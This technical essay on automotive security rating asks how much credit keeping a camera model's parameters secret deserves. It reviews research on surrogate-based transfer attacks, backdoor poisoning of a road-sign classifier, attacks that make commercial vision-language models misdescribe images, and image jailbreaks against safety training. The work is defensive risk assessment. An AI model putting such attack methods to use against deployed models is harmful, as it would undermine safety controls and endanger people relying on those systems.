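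A yes-or-no fact is also a much smaller secret than the design documents that the knowledge factor usually covers. An attacker who doesn't know the answer can prepare one attack on each kind of surrogate, which at most roughly doubles the preparation. On the ISO/SAE 21434 scale, two weeks and four weeks of work both score 4 points.

The attacker also doesn't need to know which defence the owner chose. Fenaux and colleagues attacked defended CIFAR-10 models using ten surrogates, ranging from the least to the most robust, and concluded that a surrogate's robustness mattered little to the attack's success. With one attack, called LGV, the attacker hardly needs to guess whether the model is defended. LGV made undefended CIFAR-10 models misclassify 91.9% of images when prepared on a defended surrogate of middling robustness, compared with 98.4% when prepared on undefended surrogates. Against defended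 models, the defended surrogate worked slightly better than the undefended ones.

Fenaux and colleagues take the benefit of keeping such a small secret as a sign of a wider conflict between transparency and security. Hiding the architecture or training set might help more, but they did not measure the effect of hiding either.

A better argument for the points, based on the same data, is that secrecy may matter most because it forces the attacker to use a surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because owners guard their parameters closely. Their most effective transfer attack on defended CIFAR-10 models raised the error rate from 12.3% to 29.5%, so the targets still classified about 70% of the altered images correctly. If a white-box attacker would do much better, the difference is due to secrecy.

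Raters could easily have overestimated that difference, because many earlier benchmarks prepared attacks only on undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate of defended targets. The best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the ratio was 2.15. A carmaker that cited the older benchmarks as proof that attackers need its parameters would have claimed too much.

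*Defense That Attacks* (2025) supports the correction with tests on 36 architectures. Surrogates trained to resist adversarial examples produced attacks that transferred significantly better than those from ordinary surrogates. Such surrogates are easy to get. Fenaux and colleagues took all their defended models from a public collection, so publishing a defended model may also help attackers.

### Varied and changing defences

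Secrecy would be worth more if owners had several good defences that differed enough for an attack prepared against one to fail against the others. Suppose the owner picks one of n equally good defences at random. An attack succeeds with probability a if the surrogate has the same defence as the target, and with probability b if it has a different one. An attacker who doesn't know the owner's choice succeeds with probability

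b + (a − b)/n.

Suppose a defender picks one of n defences at random, and an attack built for one defence succeeds with probability a against that defence and b against any other. An attacker who has to guess the choice succeeds with probability a/n + b(1 − 1/n). If the attacker knows the choice, this rises to a, so secrecy lowers the attacker's success rate by (a − b)(1 − 1/n). With four defences, a = 60% and b = 10%, secrecy would cut the success rate from 60% to 22.5%. If b were 55%, the rate would fall only to 56.25%.

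Fenaux and colleagues therefore recommend diverse defences, especially ones that attacks transfer poorly between, but they left testing such mixtures to future work. Their results suggest that the defences they collected are too similar, since attacks prepared on one defended model also worked on models with other defences.

A carmaker could install different defences in different cars, but an altered road sign can affect any car that passes. If four defences are equally common and a sticker pattern defeats only one of them, there is about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) that at least one of the next ten cars is vulnerable. Variety would therefore protect a chosen victim much better than traffic in general. The carmaker would also have to check that cars drive safely with each defence.

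Owners can also change a defence over time, so that a surrogate built for an old version matches the new one less well. Such changes are easier if the secret part is small. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied an e-mail service that used a publicly released model to send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. Using the model's parameters, they could mislead it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. They then developed a defence that assumes the owner keeps a small set of secrets, much like a cryptographic key. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to reach a 20% success rate.

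The owner has deployed this defence, so it is good evidence that a partly secret defence can make attacks harder in practice. It does not show how much of the improvement came from secrecy, because the model gained a defence at the same time as the attacker lost access to its parameters. Nasr and colleagues also point out that transfer and query attacks remain possible when the owner keeps such secrets.

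### What the maker would have to show

A carmaker that wants points for keeping its camera model secret must first show that it does so. A site audit can show this for the offices and servers where the maker and its suppliers develop the model, but not for the copies in the cars. ENISA distinguishes giving outsiders access to information, which the developer still controls, from handing it over, after which the developer cannot control its use. Selling a car hands over a copy of the model, so the maker also needs evidence that buyers cannot extract it.

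The case for giving points to a well-kept secret must also show that attackers need the secret. When an attack uses an open sample, ENISA has the evaluator calculate the attack potential once with the sample and once without it, and normally use the lower result. A rater could likewise score one attacker who has the secret parameters and another who prepares on the best available surrogate model, whether or not it is defended. If the surrogate attack is easier, the points for secrecy should not raise the rating.

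The maker must also show that it would notice a leak, since otherwise the secret would still get points after attackers had it. A trained model may be a single file that runs on ordinary software, so an insider could copy it far less conspicuously than a chip design. Someone reviewing access logs might notice that theft, but the logs would contain no record of an attacker extracting the model from a purchased car.

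## The case for rating the knowledge each attack route needs

Raters can avoid a general rule about secrecy by scoring the knowledge factor for each attack path rather than for the model. If a camera model's parameters are strictly confidential, an attack that uses the stolen parameters scores 11 points for knowledge, and an attack that needs only public information scores 0.

### What the existing rules count

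The wording of the older schemes supports this reading. Common Criteria evaluators list each vulnerability they find and record the level of knowledge "required to perform" it, along with the time, expertise, opportunity and equipment. For smartcards, ENISA writes that the knowledge factor "refers only to classification levels related to the identification and exploitation of vulnerabilities". A file that isn't used to find or exploit a weakness therefore adds no points to the rating, however closely its owner guards it.

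Evaluators may also match their search to the documents an attacker could obtain. If the developer protects the design, evaluators can assume that the attacker has only the public specification and user guidance, and look for attacks that need nothing more. For a camera model, that search would start with published attacks, pretrained models and public collections of road-sign images. At the three upper levels of vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria methodology, evaluators are also expected to read conference papers and university theses.

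Smartcard evaluators already face a version of the surrogate problem. An attacker can train a machine-learning model to work out a card's secret key from its power consumption, but training requires a card whose key the attacker knows. ENISA warns that the attacker might train the model on a different product and then attack the card under evaluation. Evaluators must consider that possibility under the rule for sibling products.

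### How many points a secret can add

The highest-path rule limits what secrecy can contribute. Let K be the knowledge points for the secret parameters, w the points for the other four factors in a white-box attack, and s the points for a surrogate attack that needs only public knowledge. If both attacks cause the same harm, the attacker will choose the one with the lower total:

min(w + K, s).

If the parameters were public, the lower total would be min(w, s). When the surrogate attack is the harder of the two (s > w), secrecy therefore adds

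min(K, s − w)

points. When it is no harder, secrecy adds nothing. For example, if w = 8, s = 12 and K = 11, keeping the parameters secret raises the total by 4 points, from 8 to 12. The remaining 7 points would overstate the protection.

The formula works only if both attacks cause the same harm, but a surrogate attack may mislead the target only some of the time. The five factors in ISO/SAE 21434 do not include a success rate. Smartcard evaluators account for unreliable attacks through the number of cards the attacker needs. Needing fewer than 10 cards adds no points, while needing more than 100 adds 3 points for working out the attack and 6 for repeating it. Similarly, an attacker with an unreliable sticker pattern could test more patterns or alter more signs, and a rater could count this under elapsed time or window of opportunity.

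### Working out an attack and repeating it

A rater who has chosen an attack path must still decide whose knowledge to score. One person may need a lot of information to invent an attack that others can repeat with very little. ENISA therefore has smartcard evaluators score two phases. Identification covers the effort to create the attack and show that it works on the product. This phase produces a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. Exploitation covers the effort to repeat the attack on another unit, which ENISA assumes a different attacker does by following the script.

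For the knowledge factor, the evaluators add one value from each row of this table:

| Phase | Public | Restricted | Sensitive | Critical | Critical+ (known to only a few individuals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Exploitation | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Attack not practical |

Information in the script does not count a second time, so ENISA considers it unusual for a follower to need sensitive or critical information. If the first attacker obtains a master key shared by all the cards, the exploitation phase generally scores no points on any factor. Model parameters shared by every car are similar, except that each follower still has to place an altered sign.

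Suppose an expert needs critical information to design a sticker pattern, but anyone can then print it. On the smartcard scale, knowledge scores 6 for identification and 0 for exploitation, a total of 6. A rater who counted that information in both phases would get 11.

As Breier and Hou point out, ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate the phases. The general Common Criteria methodology doesn't either. The table in ISO/SAE 21434 has one column, so the rater must choose between the designer of the pattern and the person who prints it. If the designer is an expert (6 points) who needs strictly confidential parameters (11) and up to six months (17), these three factors alone add up to 34 points. A layman who prints the finished pattern in a day scores 0 on all three. The choice of attacker can therefore move the rating for the same car from very low to high.

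Hardware attacks have the same problem. The electromagnetic-pulse attack that Breier and Hou scored can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on which attacker the rater assumes and how much access that attacker has. If the impact is rated major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

A team that uses the car standard can enter the designer and the follower as two attack paths and note whether a working pattern is already in circulation. Until someone publishes a pattern, the follower has nothing to print, so only the designer's path is available. After that, the follower's path sets the rating. ENISA treats new attack techniques similarly, with the certification body setting a date after which evaluators no longer award points for the time and expertise spent developing the technique.

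The expertise a follower needs depends on how much work remains. In ENISA's definitions, a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings it explains, while an expert can adapt an attack to a new target. A layman can print a pattern that works unchanged on every car. If each camera needs a redesigned pattern, the follower must be an expert too, and separating the phases matters much less.

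Building a surrogate model also counts toward identification. ENISA lets evaluators count specially developed software either as equipment or as time and expertise, but they may not count it again for exploitation. A rater could treat a surrogate the same way. The hardware for training one may add little to the rating, since ENISA classes even a high-end graphics card as standard equipment.

### The kinds of knowledge about a model

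"Knowledge of the model" can mean several things, and an attack may need only some of them. Two surveys, each labelled "SoK" (systematisation of knowledge), classify them in complementary ways.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, divide an attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training and the defence. They represent each piece of information as an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies it on request. One oracle O₁ dominates another, O₂, if an efficient procedure f can turn the output of the first into the output of the second:

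f(O₁(x)) = O₂(x) for every input x.

Someone with the parameters can calculate the model's confidence scores for any image, and someone with the scores can find its final answer by taking the highest. Parameters therefore rank above scores, and scores above final answers. Some kinds of information cannot be ranked this way. For example, an attacker who knows only the architecture cannot calculate the scores, and the scores do not reveal the architecture.

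Raters can use this ordering to check their classifications. If an attacker can calculate one item from another, the first cannot be harder to obtain than the second. For instance, a carmaker should not receive 11 points for hiding its model's architecture if buyers can read the parameters out of the car.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) focus on what black-box attackers have. In *SoK*, they classify 164 attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed the target's replies are, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They also note whether the attacker uses pretrained models.

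The two frameworks together suggest eight kinds of knowledge to consider for a camera model. An attacker who lacks the maker's information may have a substitute for each:

| Kind of knowledge | Possible substitute |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The parameters of a surrogate |
| Architecture | A list of common architectures |
| Training data | Public images of similar objects |
| Training method | A published method |
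| Task and labels | The official catalogue of road signs |
| Defences | Surrogates with and without a defence |
| Preprocessing, such as cropping and resizing | Trials with a purchased car |
| Detailed outputs, such as confidence scores | The car's visible reactions |

### How much each kind matters

Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 recent papers, narrowed them to 20 and compared the success of attacks that used different information. On undefended models that classify ImageNet photographs, they found these error rates:

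| What the attacker had | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Parameters, in some cases with data | 97–100% |
| Confidence scores only | 98.5% |
| Final answers only | 99.5% |
| Possible architectures, training data and training method | 19%, 72%, 80% and 93% in four attacks |

Attackers who saw only the model's final answers did as well as those who had its parameters. But the comparison leaves out the number of queries, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

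The four attacks in the last row never queried the target, and their results varied widely even though they used similar information. The least successful one had extra data. The attacks differed in method and in how much they could change an image. One could alter each colour value by 10 steps out of 256, another by 8, and a third could completely rewrite 1,024 pixels. A rater therefore cannot predict success from a list of what the attacker knows and must look at tests of the particular attack.

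Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks can come close to white-box attacks, even on defended models, when the attacker has access to the training data and method. Their evidence for defended models is weak. On CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack produced an average error rate of 42.5% on five defended models. (They print 47.52%, but the five rates they list average 42.52%.) Two white-box attacks averaged 42.1% and 41.7%, but on different models. Four of the five models the transfer attack targeted shared one type of defence. On the fifth, the attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

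Their most useful finding for raters is that most of the transfer attacks they studied trained surrogates with the target's own training method, but the papers did not mention that the attacker had to know it. Many attacks also used the target's training data. On CIFAR-10, an attack with neither the training data nor similar data misled its target on 47% of images, compared with 93% for an attack that had the training data. The two attacks used different methods and targets, so the gap only roughly indicates what the data contributed.

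A surrogate attack therefore scores 0 for knowledge if the attacker can build an adequate surrogate from public images with a published training method, but 7 if the attack works only with the carmaker's own confidential photographs. A carmaker or rater who cites a published "black-box" attack needs to check which of these cases the experiment represents.

Published research may not cover the case that matters. The taxonomy of Suya and colleagues has 24 combinations of access and data, and they found no attacks for 12 of them. Those 12 include every combination in which the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, and it plausibly describes someone who collects road-sign photographs to attack a carmaker's model. The lack of published attacks is not evidence that such an attack is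 difficult.

The amount of detail in a model's outputs can matter as much as any design document. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attack using only final answers succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks using all the confidence scores almost always succeeded. A carmaker that hides the scores may make a query attack harder even if the attacker needs no design information. The knowledge score remains 0 in that case, so the rater should reflect the added difficulty in the time and access the attack requires.

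### When a ranking reflects unequal knowledge

Comparisons between attacks can mislead raters if one attacker had more information than the other. Suya and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two query attacks. The newer one, ODS-RGF, needed fewer queries than Square Attack, but it used four surrogate models to choose them, while Square Attack used none.

Suya and colleagues combined the Square Attack with the same four surrogates. They first made adversarial examples on the surrogates and tried them on the target, then ran the Square Attack only on the images whose adversarial examples had failed.

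| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with surrogates | Yes | 100% | 117 |

When both attacks had the same information, the older one needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one. A rater who relied on the original comparison would have concluded that an attacker needs over a thousand queries, when a simple combination of known methods needs 117. Public surrogates may add nothing to the knowledge score, but they greatly reduce how much access to the target the attack needs. All the factor scores should therefore describe the same attacker, with the same information.

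Attackers can also improve their results by running an attack for longer. Researchers often stop transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, commonly 40 when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. When Suya and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for each batch of images, the success rate of one attack rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. In the car standard's table, any attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time, so the extra minutes don't change the score. A rater who took the lower success rate as proof that the attack needs the secret parameters would be adding points only because the experiment stopped too early.

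### Measuring effort on a road-sign model

If attackers can trade information for time and queries, it would help to measure all three in one unit. Schröder and Breier's *RMF* ("Risk Measurement Framework", 2024) is an attempt to measure the effort needed to attack models for automated driving.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model later misreads images containing a hidden trigger. One test of this attack used a model that classified German road signs and had no defences. When half of the training images were altered, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6%.

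The framework produced four values, three for effort and one for damage. The attack took 21 steps, of which 10 related to the attacker's knowledge, 6 to the goal and 5 to the choice of wrong label. It lasted 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) and used 9% of the processor and about 8.1 GB of graphics memory. The damage value was 4.62. Schröder and Breier found no way to combine the three effort values because they had no common scale for steps, seconds and computing resources. They also had no comparable measurements of other attacks. They concluded that a reader must interpret the four values separately.

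The framework does not measure access, which may be the hardest part of the attack, because an outsider would have to get into the carmaker's training data and replace half the images unnoticed. Counting steps is also a crude way to measure knowledge, because a step that needs a public manual counts the same as one that needs a stolen file. The damage value of 4.62 is unclear too. Schröder and Breier say they subtracted each of four performance measures from 1 and added the results, but the printed figures give 3.89.

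The study therefore supports the claim that effort is hard to reduce to one number more strongly than it supports these four values. The car standard combines unlike quantities only by assigning them points by convention. Two attacks with the same total may have very different requirements, so a team should keep the individual factor levels and the list of required information alongside the total.

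### Speed and consistency

One objection is that this much detail would make ratings slower and less consistent. Analysts already disagree about the existing factors. Breier and Hou cite a study by Greiner and colleagues, who reported that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality. Analysts differed especially in how they understood the window of opportunity. A team that classified eight kinds of knowledge for five attack paths in two phases would have to make 80 judgements about a single model.

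Most of those judgements are unnecessary. The team can classify each kind of information once for the whole product, because the protection of a file does not depend on who wants it. For each path, it then marks which kinds the attacker needs. ENISA's rule that the most closely guarded item sets the score gives

k(P) = max c(i), taken over all items i that path P requires,

where c(i) is the number of points for item i, and k(P) = 0 if the path requires no information. A path that needs restricted training data (3 points) and a confidential description of the defence (7) scores 7. The result is still one knowledge score on the same four-level scale.

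Software can do some of the remaining work. DefenseWeaver, the tool described in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, combines its scores for individual attack methods to find the most feasible path. Such a tool would have to use the highest knowledge level along the path, because adding the levels would give two steps that used the same restricted document 6 points instead of 3.

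Ratings may even become more consistent, because analysts would be answering a more specific question. They can easily disagree about how much a model's secrecy is worth in general, but they can check in a paper or a test report whether a particular attack uses the target's parameters. If they still disagree about whether an attacker could manage with a substitute, an experiment can settle it.

Incomplete lists of attack paths are a more serious problem. A team that considers only the attack with stolen parameters will give the model 11 points, and it cannot tell from the arithmetic that an easier path is missing. Breier and Hou's default prevents this error by requiring the maker to prove that the attacker needs the secret. As a similar safeguard, a team that scores each path separately should include at least one surrogate attack and one query attack for every model. It should let the secret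 raise the rating only as far as tests show that those attacks fail or take more effort.

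## Whether attacks built on a substitute model work on the hidden one

A transfer attack lets an attacker do without secret details of the target's design only if it works often enough, so a rater needs to know its success rate. An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign can design the altered sign using a substitute model, called a surrogate. The surrogate can be a trained image-recognition model the attacker downloads or one they train on photographs of road signs. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker does this without seeing any output from the target model.

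### How much of an attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple formula for the effect. They measure an attack by the target's loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest, and the gradient's length is the rate of increase. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves the image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If ε is small, the target's loss rises by about

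Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the target's gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attacker would move along g itself, which makes cos θ equal to 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that carries over.

Suppose the target classifies an image as one of two signs and gives the correct one a probability of 90%. Its answer changes when that probability falls below 50%. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, it has to rise from 0.105 to 0.693, or by about 0.59. If the gradient of the target's loss has length 4, a white-box attacker needs to move the image a distance of 0.59 / 4 ≈ 0.15. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.25 with the target's, a transfer attacker needs to move it 0.59 / (4 × 0.25) = 0.59, four times as far.

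A cosine of 0.25 is still far better than chance. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 colour values, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, with the hidden model's gradient. The surrogate's cosine is nearly a hundred times as large.

Many experiments limit the change to each colour value instead of the total distance. The attacker then raises or lowers every value by the full amount allowed, depending on the sign of the gradient for that value. If the target's gradient is equally large for every value and the surrogate has the correct sign for a share a of them, the transfer attack achieves 2a − 1 of the white-box effect. For example, a surrogate with the correct sign for 60% of the values achieves 20% of the effect.

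The formula also separates the effects of robustness and secrecy. The length of the target's gradient depends on how the maker trained the model. Demontis and colleagues found that penalising complexity during training shortened the gradients and made models harder to mislead. That resistance also hinders white-box attackers, so it does not come from secrecy. Secrecy can reduce only the cosine, by stopping attackers from building a similar surrogate.

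To test the theory, the researchers trained models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others, and the attacker never queried the target. The better the two models' gradients aligned, the closer the transfer attack came to the white-box error rate. Surrogates trained on a fifth of their images worked about as well. The conditions favoured the attacker, since both sets of images came from the same collection and the task was easy.

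The formula is less accurate for larger changes because the gradient shifts as the image changes. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. This can lead them to exploit a quirk that only the surrogate has, in which case the attack may fail on the hidden model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, reduce this problem by looking for altered images that still mislead the surrogate after further small changes in any direction.

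More calculation can even make an attack worse. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on models that match pictures with captions. The researchers removed the last of three customary stages and improved how the attack chooses words. On one dataset, the new attack improved transfer by 8% to 15% over the best earlier attack and took about 36% as long. If an elaborate attack fails, a rater cannot assume that a simpler one would fail too.

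### Where the similarity comes from

Researchers have known about transfer since 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one neural network often mislead another, even one trained on different data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes later work. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed that the examples also transfer between neural networks and other kinds of models, such as decision trees. A year later, they trained a substitute model on the target's outputs. Also in 2017, Liu and colleagues used larger models and found that examples meant to cause any error transferred easily, but examples meant to cause a particular error rarely did.

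Nobody has fully explained why models share these weaknesses. The leading suggestion, made by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that the cause lies in the data. Models learn any pattern that helps them predict the right label, including faint textures that people don't notice. If one texture accompanies stop signs in most photographs, models with quite different architectures may all depend on it, and an attacker who changes it misleads them all.

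Models may also share an origin. Developers often start with a network already trained on a large general collection (pretraining) and then adjust it to their own task. If the adjusted network keeps much of the original's sensitivity, an attacker who starts from the same public network has an advantage, even without the developer's own images.

### Causing any error and causing a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as a higher speed limit. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured how much harder targeted attacks are. They prepared seven attacks on ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, and tried them on three undefended networks with other architectures, using 500 photographs that all the models had classified correctly.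 The table shows the average success rates of PGD, a basic attack, and OPS, the attack that transferred best.

| Largest change to a colour value | Attacker's goal | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps out of 255 | Any error | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| 4 steps out of 255 | Any error | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| 16 steps out of 255 | A chosen error | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| 4 steps out of 255 | A chosen error | 0.0% | 0.3% |

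Both attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on the surrogate itself in all four settings, but few of the resulting images worked on other models when the changes were small or the goal was specific.

Wang and colleagues argue that letting attackers change a picture heavily exaggerates how well attacks transfer, because heavy distortion makes a picture harder for any model to recognise. A rater can still count such an attack as working without knowledge of the hidden model. But if distortion alone causes the error, the attacker doesn't need a substitute model either, and the result provides little evidence about whether models share weaknesses.

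The choice of surrogate also matters. With the larger change and any error counted as a success, OPS averaged 95.5% when the researchers prepared it on another ordinary network, ConvNeXt-B, and tried it on the remaining three. A team that tested only the ResNet-50 surrogate would have underestimated the attack by almost 24 percentage points.

### Defended models as surrogates and targets

A defended surrogate can make even a basic attack effective. In the same tests, PGD attacks prepared on a defended network had an average success rate of 78.5% against undefended models, compared with 6.2% for those prepared on the ordinary ResNet-50. Both figures are for the larger change.

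*Defense That Attacks* measured the effect for every combination of defended and undefended models. It used eight small surrogates to alter 2,000 photographs, again with changes of up to 16 steps, and tested the results on sixteen larger target models. The table shows how often the targets classified the altered photographs correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
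|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Defended | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Defended targets resisted attacks best when the attacks were built on undefended surrogates and worst when they were built on defended ones. The figures include mistakes the targets would have made without any attack, but those mistakes cannot explain the 35-point gap between the two kinds of surrogate, because the targets and photographs were the same for both.

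Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on maps of where small changes to an image affect each model. The maps of defended models resembled one another, while those of undefended models hardly did. Defensive training seems to make models rely on the main shapes in a picture, so different models are sensitive in the same places.

This similarity matters more than a shared architecture. Wang and colleagues prepared all seven attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on a defended ResNet-50, with changes of up to 4 steps. None succeeded more than 2.2% of the time. When they prepared the attacks on the defended model and tried them on the ordinary one, the best succeeded 6.4% of the time.

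Keeping parameters secret still protects defended models considerably when the attacker makes only small changes to the input. In tests of four defended classifiers, PGD succeeded in 30.2% of cases on average when the attacker had the target's parameters, but in only 5.8% when the attacker prepared the attack on one of the other three. Using the best of the three surrogates for each target raised the average only to about 7.2%. These figures are among the clearest evidence for awarding points for secrecy, although a stronger transfer attack might narrow the gap.

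The results for purifiers suggest the opposite. A purifier is a program that cleans an image before the model classifies it, for instance by blurring it or by adding noise and then reconstructing it. When Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers, an attacker who ignored them succeeded 16.5% of the time on average, while one who prepared the attack on a ninth purifier, without access to the eight, succeeded 79.5% of the time, even though the changes were limited to 4 steps.

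In those tests, however, the attacker had the parameters of the classifier behind the purifier. The experiment shows that hiding which purifier a system uses may do little to protect it, but not that an attack would still work if the classifier were hidden too.

### Commercial services and vision-language models

Laboratory targets may be easier to attack than commercial ones, whose owners disclose little. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested four leading commercial image-recognition services, using 180 combinations of surrogate, attack and other settings. It reports that transfer attacks performed poorly on average but could achieve stable success rates if the attacker chose the components systematically. Zhang and colleagues also tried their attack on Baidu's commercial image service, where it did better than the earlier attacks they compared it with.

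The most recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and answer in text. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another. They changed the first picture until five public surrogates represented it internally much like the second, both as a whole and in its details. At each step they also varied the brightness and colours, so the result would depend less on any one surrogate's quirks.

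The attack targeted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose parameters the researchers could not see. An attempt succeeded if another model scored the target's descriptions of the two pictures in a pair as similar enough. The table compares the attack with earlier ones on the same 1,000 pairs and the same six commercial models.

| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| COA | 0.1% |
| AnyAttack | 0.6% |
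| M-Attack | 34.8% |
| FOA | 39.7% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 53.7% |
| MPCAttack | 58.9% |
| IAU-FOA (the new attack) | 75.0% |

All seven methods used the same surrogates and the same number of steps, and changed pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. The improvement from 0.1% to 75.0% therefore came entirely from better methods, without any more knowledge of the targets, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence about what attackers will be able to do later in a car's life.

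In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer commercial models. The new attack succeeded in 55.7% to 61.4% of cases on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It averaged 66.7% across the five models, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack.

These were targeted attacks, so the old finding that targeted examples rarely transfer no longer holds in general. The much lower figures from Wang and colleagues are compatible with the new ones because their attacker had one surrogate instead of five and had to produce one exact label, whereas a description counts if it is close enough.

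Commercial models remain harder to attack than public ones. IAU-FOA averaged 86.3% on six models with public parameters, 11 points higher than its average on the first six commercial models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found direct transfer less effective on commercial models, and attributed this to the fact that they differ more from the surrogates.

Success also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that images meant to override a model's safety training transferred little or not at all among more than 40 public models, unless the models were highly similar. Evidence that attackers can make a model misdescribe a picture does not show that they can control its behaviour in other ways.

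### Experiments that favour the attacker

Many experiments make transfer look easier than it is, because the surrogate and target share training images or an architecture. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, noticed the problem when they tried to attack the services of large technology companies. They needed to train a surrogate but did not know what data the companies had used.

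The researchers designed a test around three properties: the source of the data, the model's architecture, and the class balance (the proportion of training images in each class). The attacker can match or miss the target on each, which gives eight cases. The researchers collected pictures separately through Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 72 models with three architectures and four class balances, then ran 12,960 tests.

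Architecture made the clearest difference. Attacks did better in the four cases where the surrogate and target shared an architecture, and most of them nearly failed in the other four. The exception was TI-FGSM, the only one of the seven calculated attacks designed to transfer. On the task of telling men from women, it succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases. Two of the four cases with a shared architecture used pictures from different search engines, so different data alone did not prevent transfer.

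Alecci and colleagues also tried six simple alterations that need no surrogate, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. These beat the calculated attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons per task, mostly when the surrogate and the hidden model had different architectures. An attacker with a poor surrogate may therefore do better without one. Models that were nearly perfect at their task resisted transferred attacks best, which is encouraging for a well-tested road-sign model.

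Class balance also mattered. If the target's training data had few examples of one class, attackers could easily make the target misclassify members of that class, but they had great difficulty making it mistake the common class for the rare one. A carmaker's model might therefore be easier to fool on rare road signs than on common ones.

The study has limits. Six of the seven calculated attacks were not designed to transfer, so their failures are little evidence of how well the best available attack would work. The researchers also allowed changes of up to 30% of a colour's full range, nearly ten times the 8 steps out of 255 that many studies permit. They examined the effect of the data source by comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. In both directions, the surrogate and target were trained on data from different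 sources, so the comparison cannot show how much an attacker loses by lacking the target's data.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) later applied a simpler version of the test, with balanced classes, to five models that detect manipulated pictures of people, using two datasets. The attacks remained effective even when the surrogate and target differed in data and architecture.

### The best of many surrogates

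Averages can also make a target look safer than it is. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) examined this with 60 deepfake detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (the main network that extracts patterns from an image), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated training images. Each detector served as both surrogate and target, giving 3,540 pairs of different detectors.

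The attacker had to make a detector accept a manipulated image as authentic while changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The researchers altered 2,000 images with two attacks. One was a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The other, CW-EOT, looks for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts, size changes and noise.

| Attacker's position | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
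|---|---|---|---|
| Has the target's parameters | 99.8% | 100.0% | – |
| Uses one surrogate (average over all) | 7.2% | 19.5% | – |
| Uses the best surrogate for each image, without the target's backbone or full training set | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Uses the best surrogate for each image, with any detector except the target | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

An attacker who chose one surrogate at random would usually fail, so secrecy would appear to protect the detector well. But nearly two thirds of the attacks succeeded when the attacker could use whichever surrogate worked for each image, even though no surrogate had the target's backbone or its complete training set. Mamede and colleagues conclude that weak transfer from a single surrogate is not evidence that the target is robust.

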